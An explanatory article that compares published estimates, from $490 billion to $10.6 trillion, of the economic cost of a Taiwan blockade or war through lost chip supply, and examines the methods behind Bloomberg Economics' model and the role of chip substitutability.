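# What a Taiwan conflict would cost the world economy through lost chip supply

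## What have the estimates found, and what do they measure?

Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips and a large share of its ordinary ones. China claims the island as its territory, and a Chinese blockade or a war over Taiwan would keep those chips from the factories that build phones, servers, cars and machinery. Since 2021, industry bodies, research firms and US officials have tried to estimate the damage. The lowest headline figure, $490 billion, comes from the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies (BCG and SIA, 2021). The highest, $10.6 trillion, comes from Bloomberg Economics (2026), the research arm of the Bloomberg news company.

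The $490 billion and $10.6 trillion estimates do not contradict each other, because they measure different losses. The first is the revenue that makers of electronic devices would lose in a year without Taiwanese chip production. The second is the fall in world economic output in the first year of a war between the United States and China, and it includes the effects of closed sea lanes, broken trade ties and falling share prices as well as missing chips. Most of the estimates in between differ from both in what they count, the conflict they assume, or both.

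### What Taiwan makes

Many companies that sell chips do not make them. Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm design their processors and pay a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Taiwanese firms pioneered this business in the late 1980s and 1990s. One of them, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), took in nearly $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 72.5% of world foundry revenue, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung of South Korea came second with 5.9%, and UMC, another Taiwanese foundry, had 3.9%.

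Revenue shares are a poor guide to how much supply a cutoff would remove, since TSMC also has plants abroad, including in Arizona, and some large producers, such as Intel, mostly make their own chips. Taiwan's share of the world's production capacity is more useful, and it varies by type of chip. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing in nanometres, with lower numbers for newer methods. Leading-edge chips, the processors in phones and AI systems, come from the newest methods. Mature chips come from older ones and go into cars, appliances and industrial machines.

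BCG and SIA estimated that in 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) below 10 nanometres, and South Korea had the other 8%. Taiwan's share was 28% for logic chips of 10 to 22 nanometres, 47% for those of 28 to 45, and 31% for older ones. Its share of capacity for all chips, including memory, was 20%. Bloomberg Economics estimates that in 2024 Taiwan had 62% of capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones.

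The 92% and 62% figures are from counts five years apart that may define "advanced" differently, so the fall does not show that Taiwan has lost its lead. Several of the estimates below use the older figure, which implies a much deeper shortage than the newer one.

### A blockade and a war

In a blockade scenario, China stops trade between Taiwan and the rest of the world without a full-scale war. Chinese ships and aircraft would turn traffic back, perhaps in the name of customs inspection. The chip plants could have to stop even if they were undamaged, because they need imported supplies and a lot of power. Taiwan produces only 12% of its energy at home and imports most of the rest as liquefied natural gas, according to the Institute for Economics and Peace (IEP, 2023), a think tank that studies the costs of conflict.

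In a war scenario, China invades Taiwan and the United States joins the fighting. China and the United States also stop trading with each other, the fighting disrupts ports and shipping across East Asia, and Taiwan's chip plants may be destroyed. Bloomberg Economics estimates the loss at 5.3% of world GDP for a year-long blockade and 9.6% for a year of war, so the choice of scenario alone nearly doubles the estimate.

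Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) begins its range of scenarios with a milder case, a Chinese customs quarantine in which China might stop only selected ships. None of the large figures applies to this case, because they all assume that Taiwan's chips, or a large part of its trade, disappear from the world market.

### Revenue, value added and GDP

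Revenue is the easiest quantity to find and the easiest to misread. Suppose a foundry buys $20 of materials and sells a processor for $50. A phone maker buys the processor and $350 of other parts, then sells the phone for $800. Together the two firms have $850 in revenue, but that total counts the processor twice, once when the foundry sells it and again in the price of the phone.

Measuring value added avoids this double counting. A firm's value added is the value of its output minus the cost of the inputs it buys. It is $30 for the foundry and $400 for the phone maker. The sum of value added across all sectors of an economy is its GDP. Bloomberg Economics estimates that the sectors that buy chips as direct inputs add almost $6 trillion of value a year, or 5.3% of world GDP.

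Without the processor, the phone maker loses $800 of revenue. GDP falls by at least $430, the value that the foundry and the phone maker no longer add. The fall approaches $800 if the firms that supplied the materials and other parts cannot find other buyers and stand idle too. The ratio of lost GDP to lost revenue therefore depends on what happens to the other firms in the chain, and to firms outside it, such as a delivery company that cannot replace its phones.

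International trade figures carry the same risk of double counting, on a larger scale. BCG and SIA put world trade in chips at $1.7 trillion in 2019, more than four times the value of all the chips sold that year. The trade figure adds imports to exports, and a chip can cross several borders on its way into a finished product.

Some estimates report activity at risk, meaning the yearly value of sales, trade or investment that a conflict could interrupt, rather than the effect on GDP. These figures measure exposure. The actual loss could be smaller, because part of the activity might continue by another route, or larger, because the damage might spread well beyond it.

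### Rhodium Group's blockade analysis

The most widely quoted blockade figure is of this last kind. It comes from Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, which draws on research the firm did in 2022. Rhodium assumed a blockade that halts all trade between Taiwan and the rest of the world, estimated the economic activity that would be at risk at the outset, and expressed it as a yearly rate. It did not forecast how the crisis would develop. The total has three parts.

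The largest, $1.6 trillion, is revenue in industries that depend on Taiwanese chips, such as electronics, computing and cars. Rhodium obtained it with one simplifying rule: an industry loses revenue in direct proportion to the share of its chips that it buys from TSMC. For each industry,

revenue at risk = yearly revenue × share of chips from TSMC,

and the $1.6 trillion is the sum. By the estimates that Rhodium cites, TSMC makes 70% of the world's smartphone chipsets and 35% of its automotive microcontrollers, the small processors that run functions such as braking. If an industry with $1 trillion of sales bought 35% of its chips from TSMC, the rule would put $350 billion at risk. Rhodium took the revenue figures from market research firms, and its note gives the rule and the total without the sums for each industry.

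The rule is crude and can err in either direction. A car needs every one of its microcontrollers, so a carmaker that loses a third of its supply may have to cut production by more than a third. Or it may lose far less, if it saves its remaining chips for expensive models or finds another supplier. The loss depends on how easily firms can replace a chip, which Rhodium did not model. Rhodium also counted only chips from TSMC, and leaving out UMC and the smaller Taiwanese foundries lowers its estimate.

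The second part is the rest of Taiwan's trade. Taiwan imported and exported $922 billion of goods and services in 2021, but adding all of that to the $1.6 trillion would have counted some trade twice. Some parts enter Taiwan and leave again inside other products, so Rhodium used OECD data on trade in value added instead. To exclude the electronics trade already reflected in the $1.6 trillion, it also removed all value added in computers, electronics, optical equipment and motor vehicles. That left $565 billion, made up of $373 billion of other countries' value added that goes to Taiwan and $192 billion of Taiwanese value added that goes abroad.

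The third part covers the trade China could lose if banks cut back on credit. Exporters and importers rely on short-term credit while goods are in transit. Banks provide $6.5 trillion to $8 trillion of it a year, supporting as much as a third of world trade. This credit became scarce in the 2008 financial crisis, and by one estimate the shortage caused almost a fifth of the total drop in trade. Rhodium assumed that in a blockade, credit for trade with China would become at least as scarce as it did in 2008, because lenders would fear future sanctions. On that assumption, more than $270 billion of trade between China and the rest of the world is at risk.

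The three parts add up to about $2.4 trillion. Rhodium says only "well over two trillion dollars", which is sensibly vague because the sum combines company revenue, trade measured in value added, and the effect of bank credit on trade flows.

Rhodium's estimate excluded military escalation and sanctions. Rhodium and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, later put the cost of full sanctions by the G7 countries at $3 trillion, as Magnier reported in the South China Morning Post. The estimate also excluded second-order effects, such as the difficulties e-commerce, logistics and ride-hailing firms would face without new equipment, which Rhodium thought would probably add trillions. Rhodium described investors' exposure but did not add it to the total: foreigners held more than $1 trillion of shares and bonds in mainland China in mid-2022, and another $775 billion of Chinese shares listed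 in the United States. A fall in the price of these holdings would reduce wealth, which is different from losing a year's production.

Rhodium writes that it does "not purport to estimate GDP losses". Company revenue includes the cost of bought-in parts, whose makers might sell them elsewhere, and traders could redirect some of the goods. Both would make the GDP loss smaller than $2.4 trillion, while the second-order effects that Rhodium leaves out would make it larger. Rhodium calls its total a floor, which is reasonable for the activity that a blockade would expose but not for the loss of GDP.

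The distinction between exposure and loss soon disappeared. In November 2022 the US State Department was sharing Rhodium research with allied governments, and press reports, including investingLive's *US says conflict & a Chinese blockade of Taiwan trade would spark...* (2022), described its content as $2.5 trillion in "economic losses". That number is so close to the $2.4 trillion exposure figure that it probably comes from the same calculation.

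### The other estimates

BCG and SIA had used a similar rule a year earlier and reached a far smaller number. They assumed that Taiwan's foundries would halt completely for one year, from any cause, and their examples of past disruptions are mostly earthquakes, fires and power cuts. They estimated that the foundries would lose $42 billion in revenue and makers of electronic devices would lose $490 billion. They based the second figure on the share of computers, servers, smartphones, automotive electronics and industrial cameras that run on chips from Taiwanese plants. If the halt became permanent, they estimated that the rest of the world would need at least three years and $350 billion to build replacement capacity.

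Rhodium's $1.6 trillion is more than three times the BCG and SIA estimate, probably partly because they treat the car industry differently. BCG and SIA counted automotive electronics, while Rhodium seems to have counted the revenue of the car industry itself, and a car sells for far more than the electronics inside it.

The $42 billion figure is also out of date. TSMC alone earned more than that in the third quarter of 2026, when it took in $46.7 billion (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). Its 2025 sales were $122.5 billion, according to Focus Taiwan, a Taiwanese news service. Multiplying the new revenue by the old ratio of twelve would not give a sound update, because much of the recent growth comes from AI processors and higher prices per chip, which may not raise phone or car sales proportionally.

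In May 2023, a senator asked Avril Haines, then the US Director of National Intelligence, about an invasion. She said that if TSMC's production "is blocked", the global financial impact would run from $600 billion to over $1 trillion a year for the first several years (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Worldwide Threats*, 2023). Landay's press report, *Top US spy says Chinese invasion halting Taiwan chip production would be...*, dropped the "over" and put the top of the range at $1 trillion. Haines called the figure "the general estimate" and offered no method, so it is unclear whether it refers to revenue or GDP. Unlike the other figures, hers is an annual rate over several years, and three years at that rate would cost from $1.8 trillion to over $3 trillion.

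A much more pessimistic estimate stayed confidential for almost four years. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Semiconductor Industry Association hired the consulting firm McKinsey to estimate what would happen if companies could not get chips from Taiwan. The New York Times disclosed the result in February 2026. According to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, McKinsey expected US economic output to fall by 11%, or $2.5 trillion, and China's by 16%, or $2.8 trillion. The US figure equals the State Department's $2.5 trillion only by coincidence, since the State Department's covers the whole world.

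These are steep falls in output. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a full war would reduce output by 6.6% in the United States and 11% in China, and both losses are smaller than those McKinsey estimates from a chip cutoff. We can't tell why without the method. The same report credited Taiwan with enabling roughly $10 trillion of the world's GDP. That figure measures dependence and is unrelated to Bloomberg's $10 trillion estimate of the cost of a war.

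IEP looked only at trade and estimated that a blockade would lower world output by $2.7 trillion, or 2.8%, in the first year. It assumed that every country would lose 40% of its trade with Taiwan and that firms could reroute or replace the other 60%. It also assumed that OECD countries would lose 20% of their trade with China, and other countries 15%, because shipping, insurance and credit would become more expensive and firms would fear sanctions. IEP then assumed that each 1% fall in trade as a share of GDP lowers output by 1.25%. Almost 60% of the estimated loss falls on China and Taiwan, whose economies would shrink by about 7% and 40%.

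The 1.25 is the middle of a range, from 0.5 to 2, that IEP drew from earlier studies. The loss is proportional to it, so the ends of the range would give about $1.1 trillion and $4.3 trillion. More important for chips, the method treats a processor the same as clothing of equal value. It counts the lost sale of the processor but leaves out the output lost when a factory stops because it can't get one. IEP's $2.7 trillion is close to Rhodium's $2.4 trillion only by coincidence, since Rhodium's total comes mostly from chips and IEP's mostly from China's trade. A later article on Vision of Humanity, IEP's website, gives a figure of $10 trillion for a full-scale conflict but does not explain how IEP arrived at it.

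Bloomberg Economics first published its model in January 2024, in *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, and revised it in 2026. Its blockade estimate and IEP's are the most comparable of the estimates, since both measure the fall in world output over one year. Bloomberg's is nearly twice as high. IEP leaves out idle factories, which probably explains much of the gap.

| Author | Year | Scenario | Quantity measured | Duration | Figure |
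|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG and SIA | 2021 | Complete halt of Taiwan's foundries, any cause | Revenue of foundries; revenue of device makers | One year | $42 billion; $490 billion |
| Rhodium Group | 2022 (research) | Blockade | Activity at risk | Yearly rate at the outset | About $2.4 trillion |
| State Department version, reported by investingLive | 2022 | Blockade | "Economic losses" | Not stated | $2.5 trillion |
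| McKinsey for SIA, reported by Mickle | 2022, disclosed 2026 | No chips from Taiwan | Fall in national output | Not stated | US 11% ($2.5 trillion); China 16% ($2.8 trillion) |
| Haines, to the Senate Armed Services Committee | 2023 | Invasion that blocks TSMC's production | Global financial impact, undefined | Each of the first several years | $600 billion to over $1 trillion |
| IEP | 2023 | Blockade | Fall in world output, through trade only | First year | $2.7 trillion (2.8%) |
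| Bloomberg Economics | 2024 | Blockade; war | GDP loss | First year | 5%; about $10 trillion |
| Bloomberg Economics | 2026 | Blockade; war | GDP loss | First year | 5.3%; $10.6 trillion (9.6%) |

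## How does Bloomberg Economics reach $10 trillion?

Bloomberg Economics adds up the damage from missing chips, interrupted trade and a shock to financial markets. Its economists decide how severe each would be in a blockade and in a war, then estimate how far GDP would fall in a year. This section describes the February 2026 version unless it gives another date.

### From missing chips to idle factories

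The model starts by removing Taiwan's share of the world's chipmaking capacity, 62% for the most advanced logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. In a blockade, the chip shock is limited to that loss. In a war, Bloomberg Economics assumes that China also stops exporting chips, which removes another 32% of the world's capacity for mature chips. Export controls, blocked shipping and the loss of Taiwanese materials and packaging then hold back chip production elsewhere.

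The model then cuts output in line with chip supply in the five sectors that buy chips as direct inputs: computers and electronics, electrical equipment, machinery, motor vehicles, and other transport equipment. In a blockade, production falls by 60% for advanced electronics such as smartphones and by 30% in sectors that use older chips, such as cars and home electronics. In a war, the cuts outside China are 75% for advanced electronics and 65% for sectors that use older chips, while Chinese manufacturers face a shortfall of only 30% because they can use the chips that China stops exporting.

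These figures are averages across industries with very different exposure. In the same report, Bloomberg Intelligence, the company's team of industry analysts, expects smartphone sales to fall by as much as 80% but PC revenue by only 30% to 40%, since Intel supplies more than 70% of PC processors. Carmakers get about 18% of their chips from Taiwan, but the model cuts their output by 30% in a blockade.

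A factory that stops also stops buying from its suppliers. The economists trace these losses with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Suppose carmakers spend 10 cents of every dollar of sales on metal, and metal firms spend 20 cents of every dollar on electricity. A $100 billion fall in car output then costs metal firms $10 billion and power companies $2 billion, with smaller losses further up the chain. The standard formula adds up all the rounds at once:

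total fall in output = (I − A)⁻¹ × direct fall in output,

where A is the table of spending shares and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. To get from output to GDP, economists count only the value added in each industry.

### Tariffs, closed ports and falling markets

In the war scenario, trade between the United States and China drops to zero. US allies, including the EU, Japan, South Korea, the UK, Canada and Mexico, put 50% tariffs on Chinese goods, and China retaliates in proportion. In the blockade scenario, tariffs are 50% between the United States and China and 25% between China and the allies. Bloomberg Economics uses tariffs to represent everything governments might do, including financial sanctions, export bans and limits on investment.

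In the war scenario, ports in China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia also lose capacity. The economists work out which goods would not arrive using a model of world shipping by Verschuur, Koks and Hall, who estimated how much of each country's trade passes through each of 1,380 ports. Industries that lose exports then produce less.

Many industries would lose both chips and customers, and adding the two losses together would overstate the damage. For example, a car industry might have chips for only 35% of its usual output and, because of tariffs and closed ports, buyers for only 60%. The losses of 65% and 40% add up to more than the industry makes. But the industry can't lose the sale of a car it never built, so if the remaining buyers take everything it can still make, output falls by 65%. Bloomberg Economics therefore keeps only the larger of the two shocks in each industry.

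The rule gives the smallest loss consistent with both shocks. Within one industry, some firms may run out of chips while others that still have chips lose their export markets. If the two shocks hit firms independently, only 21% of the industry's output would remain (35% of 60%), a loss of 79% instead of 65%.

Last, Bloomberg Economics estimates the effect of the financial shock, using a statistical model of how output, share prices and other variables in many countries have moved together in the past. The shock is a jump in the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing over the next month. The jump is five standard deviations in a war and two in a blockade. Bloomberg says the larger jump is similar to the rise after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That seems mild for a war between the world's two largest economies, since the VIX went more than twice as high in both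 2008 and March 2020.

### The results and a rough check

A year of war would cost $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world GDP, with losses spread unevenly across countries. Output would fall by 6.6% in the United States, 10.9% in the EU, 11% in China, 14.7% in Japan and 23% in South Korea. Bloomberg Economics assumed a 40% loss for Taiwan based on other modern conflicts, rather than calculating it with its model. A year-long blockade would reduce output by 5.3% worldwide, 3.2% in the United States and 8.9% in China.

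Taiwan loses 12.5% of its output in the blockade, which looks low for an island that would have no foreign trade and little fuel for a year. IEP put the loss at about 40%. The difference hardly affects the world total, because Taiwan produces less than 1% of world output.

Chips account for about two-thirds of South Korea's loss in a war. Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* attributes 15.5 percentage points of the loss to semiconductors, 6 to trade and 1.5 to finance. The newspaper presents these as losses by industry, but they match the model's three channels and add up to the full 23%.

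The published inputs allow a rough estimate of how much of the loss in world GDP comes directly from chip-using sectors, though this is not Bloomberg's own breakdown. Those sectors produce 5.3% of world value added, which happens to be the same percentage as the GDP loss in a blockade. If they all lost 30% of their output, world GDP would fall by 1.6%, and if they all lost 60%, it would fall by 3.2%. The direct loss in a blockade must lie between those figures, so spillovers to other industries, tariffs and the financial shock must account for the other 2.1 to 3.7 points. In a war, even a 75% cut in every chip-using sector, including China's, would directly reduce world GDP by only 4%, so at least 5.6 of the 9.6 points must come from elsewhere.

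Spillovers to other industries probably explain a good part of this. Bloomberg Economics also modeled an extreme war case in which all chip-using production stops, and the loss rose above 15% of world GDP. The direct loss is at least 1.6% of world GDP in the ordinary war scenario and 5.3% in the extreme one, so it grows by at most 3.7 points, while the total loss grows by more than 5.4. If the other assumptions stay the same, each extra dollar of direct loss brings at least another 45 cents of losses in other industries.

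### How the figures have changed

The January 2024 version, reprinted in The Jerusalem Post, estimated that a war would cut world GDP by 10.2%. That is a larger share of GDP than in the 2026 estimate but slightly less in dollars, because the world economy has since grown. Leonard (2026), in *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem*, reports still lower figures from June 2026, in which world GDP would fall by more than 8% and the EU would lose about $2 trillion. Germany's economy would shrink by about 14%, "roughly twice as much as the US or China", which implies a loss of about 7% for each.

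| | January 2024 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in advanced electronics, blockade / war | 60% / 85% | 60% / 75% outside China | not reported |
| Cut in other chip-using sectors, blockade / war | 35% / 62% | 30% / 65% outside China | not reported |
| World GDP loss, war | 10.2% | 9.6% | over 8% |
| China, war | 16.7% | 11% | about 7% (implied) |
| United States, war | 6.7% | 6.6% | about 7% (implied) |
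| World GDP loss, blockade | 5% | 5.3% | not reported |
| China, blockade | 8.9% | 8.9% | not reported |

China's loss in a war changed the most between the first two versions. Several of the methods Bloomberg Economics listed in 2024 differ from those of 2026. In 2024 it used OECD trade data for 2018, rather than the 2022 data it used in 2026. It estimated the effect of tariffs with the World Trade Organization's Global Trade Model, which simulates how prices and trade adjust across the world economy. The 2026 version keeps only the larger shock in each industry, a rule that is not in the 2024 list of methods. If the 2024 version added the two shocks together, the new rule would have lowered the estimated losses.

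China's result most likely improved because Bloomberg Economics changed how it treats China's own chips. The 2024 method note gave one set of output cuts, with no exception for China, while the 2026 version assumes that Chinese factories keep the chips China no longer exports. This change does not affect China's blockade loss, which is the same in both versions. But Bloomberg Economics does not explain the revision, and the new trade method may also have contributed.

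The June figures are harder to explain because Leonard gives no method for them. Leonard attributes Germany's large loss to its dependence on Taiwanese chips and Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The February model left out such minerals. If the June model includes them, they should have increased the world loss, so some other assumption must have become milder.

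### A year of conflict, without the minerals

Bloomberg Economics assumes that both scenarios last a year, for simplicity and to make the results comparable with its other work on political crises. It considers a war of a few months plausible, and it expects that a blockade would end well before a year was up. At the same rate of loss, a three-month blockade would cost about 1.3% of a year's world GDP. The true figure could be lower, because manufacturers would start with some chips in stock, or higher, because idle plants could need months to resume exports.

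Even a short war would cause a chip shortage lasting long after a ceasefire if the fighting destroyed the plants. BCG and SIA estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundry capacity would take at least three years, but Bloomberg's total covers only the first year. The $10.6 trillion estimate may therefore be too low if the plants are destroyed, though it may be too high for a brief conflict that spares them.

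Tariffs are a poor substitute for sanctions in the model because buyers can still trade by paying them. Banning the export of a part, or cutting off the bank that handles the payment, may stop the trade altogether. Whether the model's tariffs are too mild depends on the scenario. In *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a study for the German Marshall Fund, Logan Wright and Charlie Vest of Rhodium Group consider near-total embargoes on China highly probable in a major war, which would be much harsher than a 50% tariff from US allies. In a minor conflict, they doubt that governments would impose broad sanctions at all, because sanctions work only if a large group of countries agrees to bear the cost, and reaching that agreement takes time.

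Bloomberg Economics acknowledges that it left out critical minerals and products made from them, such as magnets. China dominates their production and would probably ban their export as soon as a conflict began. More generally, as Bloomberg describes its method, the trade calculation counts the losses of industries that can't export their goods, but not those of industries that can't get the inputs they need. If an oil shipment can't reach China, for example, the calculation includes the oil exporter's loss but not the loss to the Chinese factory that runs short of fuel. Chips are the only input for which the model also counts the buyers' lost production.

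The gap could matter a great deal for China. In 2024, 58% of its seaborne imports passed through the Taiwan Strait, including oil, coal, gas and metal ores, according to a think-tank report that IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026) summarises. If the strait alone closed, the damage would be small, because ships could sail east of Taiwan using only a little more fuel, as Wright and Vest point out. But in a war, the fighting could easily reach those waters.

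The model also applies the same percentage cuts to every country outside China, as if each received its usual share of the remaining chips. Leonard reports that EU officials once ran an exercise in which Taiwan's chip exports halved, and felt confident that their economies would cope. Delegates representing Taipei and Washington then told them that the United States would get all the remaining chips, because Taiwan depends on it for military support. Such an allocation would make the American loss smaller than Bloomberg's estimate and the European loss larger.

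### How early markets would react

The model has one financial shock per scenario and does not show when it would arrive. *Scared Strait*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, provides some evidence on timing. It describes closed-door exercises that CSIS held before Taiwan's January 2024 election, in which hedge funds, pension funds, investment banks and multinational companies said how they would respond to crises ranging from an accidental collision to an invasion.

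After a collision between a Chinese and a Taiwanese fighter jet, for example, the fastest hedge funds would sell much of their Chinese and Taiwanese holdings within hours. They would also sell shares in Chinese companies listed in the United States, in case of sanctions. They might do this even if they expected the crisis to pass, because if they waited, they could be among the last to sell. Production and trade would suffer more slowly, and financial distress would seriously harm them only if the crisis dragged on.

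So markets could fall well before anyone ran short of chips, and in crises much milder than Bloomberg's blockade. The participants also expected a war, or the belief that one was about to start, to move markets far more than financial sanctions would in the near term. CSIS did not quantify these effects, and investors may act differently with real money than they say they would in an exercise. Still, the exercises give little support to the assumption that a war shock would be no larger than the one in 2022. Bloomberg Economics itself warns that the shock could be bigger, given how heavily investors have bet on AI.

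### What China would lose, and whether that deters it

An 11% fall in China's GDP is roughly $2 trillion, about a fifth of the $10 trillion global loss. Wright and Vest don't estimate China's loss themselves. They write that even a limited conflict would cost China trillions, but the figures they cite, Rhodium's $2 trillion to $3 trillion and Bloomberg's $10 trillion, are for the world. They describe losses that Bloomberg's model handles crudely or not at all. Sanctions on China's banks would weaken its currency and make imported energy and raw materials more expensive. Other governments could also freeze or seize much of the $3.1 trillion of assets that China holds abroad. These losses are reasons to think that 11% is too low for a long war.

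Bloomberg's economists ended their 2024 analysis by saying that a war would cost every side so much that all of them have a strong incentive to avoid it. The United States Institute of Peace article *Costly Conflict* gives this view some support. It cites the author Dmitri Alperovitch, who argues that a blockade would defeat its own purpose because it would probably cut China off from the advanced chips its economy needs. But the article concedes that nobody knows how much loss China's leader, Xi Jinping, would accept.

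Wright and Vest think that whether economic losses would deter China depends on the kind of conflict. China would start a major war only if its leaders were already so committed that the economic damage was secondary, so a forecast of trillions in losses would not stop them. Costs matter more in a limited action meant to send a political signal. Demand inside China is weak, partly because lending now grows about half as fast as it did between 2007 and 2016, so the country relies on foreign customers for growth. During a limited action, China would have to threaten escalation while assuring those customers that business would soon return to normal. The longer Taiwan and its partners held out, the more likely China would be to back down.

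The two authors recognise a weak point in that argument. Taiwan reportedly stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, while manufacturers abroad hold enough chips for several weeks. China could therefore blockade the island, extract a concession and lift the blockade before foreign factories ran short. The year-long losses in Bloomberg's model would not occur, so the prospect of them would do little to deter such a plan.

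Even the economic costs of a larger conflict may not determine what China decides. Bonnie Glaser, who edited the German Marshall Fund study, notes that Xi might consider inaction worse for himself than attacking, for example if he believed that Taiwan was about to separate permanently. Brookings (2026) summarised five papers on US policy, and four of their authors thought that outsiders could influence China's decision. They mainly recommended making China's leaders doubt that an attack would succeed or be wise.

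Jennifer Welch, the chief geoeconomics analyst at Bloomberg Economics, told Leonard in June 2026 that "deterrence may be at its weakest point in years". Leonard links the decline to doubts about Donald Trump's willingness to support Taiwan, the depletion of American weapons stocks in the war against Iran, and China's military spending. If Welch is right, the expected cost of a war, though still enormous, has not been enough to offset those changes.

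## How much of the loss depends on chips being irreplaceable?

The largest estimates assume that a factory with 60% fewer chips makes 60% fewer products. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily producers can replace a scarce input with others. Bloomberg Economics and Rhodium Group both, in effect, set it at zero, which means that producers can't replace the missing chips. If the true value is even slightly higher, the loss could be much smaller.

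### Why the loss can be ten times the value of the chips

The loss from a chip shortage depends heavily on how much time the economy has to adjust. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, illustrate this with a chip market worth $500 billion a year, whose chips go into final goods worth about $5 trillion. In their example, a 5% disruption to chip production costs about $250 billion while factories stand idle for lack of chips, but only about $25 billion once the economy has fully adjusted.

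The smaller figure follows from Hulten's theorem (1978), which holds that when an industry becomes slightly less productive, GDP falls in proportion to what the economy spends on that industry's product. If chipmakers become 5% less productive, the economy can still have nearly all the chips it wants by using about 5% more labour and materials to make them. That costs 5% of $500 billion, whatever the chips are used for. The theorem applies only to small shocks, and only after workers have moved and prices have changed.

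In the short run, none of that has happened. Firms can't find new suppliers, contracts fix prices, and every customer receives 5% fewer chips than it ordered. Products also have fixed recipes, so a carmaker with 5% too few chips builds 5% fewer cars, however many seats and engines it has. The price of the chip drops out of the calculation:

short-run loss = share of supply lost × value of all final goods that depend on the input.

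This is an upper limit, because the loss is smaller if some manufacturers have an unaffected supplier or a design that doesn't need the chip. The loss reaches the limit when the shock hits every maker of the input equally and no product has an alternative design. A manufacturer that needs several kinds of chip can also produce only as much as its scarcest chip allows. If it is short of 10% of its memory chips and 40% of its microcontrollers, it loses 40% of its output.

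In the first year of a Taiwan cutoff, the short-run case is much closer to the truth, because the $25 billion result relies on increased chip production and new plants take years to build. Miao (2024), in *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, finds that no new companies are entering advanced chip manufacturing and that those that leave rarely return. Prices for each new generation of chips fall quickly while the cost of building capacity stays about the same, so only the first firms to produce each generation earn back their research spending. But chip buyers can adjust sooner than chipmakers, and much of the disagreement over the headline figures is about the size of that head start.

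One way they adjust is to bid for the remaining chips. Suppose 1,000 identical chips go into 500 cars worth $30,000 each and 500 toys worth $30 each, and 100 of the chips disappear. If every buyer loses a tenth of its supply, 50 cars and 50 toys don't get made, a loss of about $1.5 million. If carmakers can outbid toymakers, the loss is 100 toys, worth $3,000. Elliott and Jackson call the period when prices can move but workers and production methods can't the medium run, and they show that the loss can then fall anywhere between the two extremes.

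Reallocation helps less in a large shortage. If 600 chips were missing in the same example, the toymakers would give up all 500 of theirs and the carmakers another 100. The loss would be about $3 million, compared with $9 million if everyone shared the shortage equally. Real chips are also less interchangeable than those in the example. A phone processor can't run a car's brakes, and a foundry that switches a production line to another design needs months to deliver. Bidding should still make the loss smaller than Bloomberg's estimate, because Bloomberg's model cuts output by the same percentage across each broad group of products, whether they are cheap or expensive.

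### One shortage at different elasticities

The standard constant-elasticity formula shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose that chips make up 5% of a sector's costs, an illustrative figure, since the share differs from product to product. If the sector keeps a fraction r of its chips and all of its other inputs, then

share of output that remains = (0.95 + 0.05 × r^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ,

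where σ is the elasticity of substitution. For a 60% shortage, r is 0.4. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula reduces to 1 ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 ÷ 0.4), or 0.93, so the sector loses 7% of its output.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost in a 60% shortage | Output lost in a 30% shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 2.1% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 8% |
| 0 (no substitution) | 60% | 30% |

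The two shortages are roughly those that Bloomberg Economics assumes for advanced and older chips in a blockade. Raising the elasticity from zero to 0.1 reduces the loss from a 30% shortage by almost three-quarters, but the loss from a 60% shortage by only about a quarter. This is because firms can do without some chips at little cost, for example by dropping features, but the last ones are the hardest to give up.

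Bloomberg's cuts imply a direct loss of 1.6% to 3.2% of world GDP in a blockade. The same shortages would cost 0.4% to 2.3% with an elasticity of 0.1, and 0.2% to 1.2% with an elasticity of 0.2.

Veetil and Vemmarath (2026), in *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions*, use the same formula to model closed sea passages. They choose an elasticity of 0.5, based on earlier studies of how production responds to shocks, and the harshest setting they test is equivalent to 0.2. But their elasticity describes how well one broad category of inputs can replace another, such as chemicals for electronics. A particular chip soldered to a particular circuit board is much harder to replace.

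The loss also depends on how long firms have had to adapt. Elliott and Jackson cite one study in which firms could barely replace missing inputs within a quarter, and another in which they could partly replace them within a year. A cutoff would therefore probably start near the bottom of the table and move up as firms redesigned their products. That makes Bloomberg's cuts plausible for the first months but too severe for the year as a whole, unless no firm can redesign its products to work without the missing chips.

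Elliott and Jackson object that even a very low elasticity doesn't describe the short run well. A model based on elasticities still lets prices direct scarce goods to the buyers who value them most, while in a sudden shortage workers stand idle and contracts commit chips to less valuable uses. If they are right, the figures in the table are too low for the first weeks.

### Real shortages, in Japan and in the car industry

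The 2011 earthquake in Japan is one of the best-studied supply shocks. Losses in the area it struck directly took less than 0.1 percentage points off Japan's GDP growth, but an analysis that Elliott and Jackson cite puts the total loss at 0.47 points. Most of the damage was to companies elsewhere that bought from or sold to the affected firms, and it faded slowly over the following year. This supports the large spillovers in Bloomberg's model, but gives less support to holding the loss constant for twelve months.

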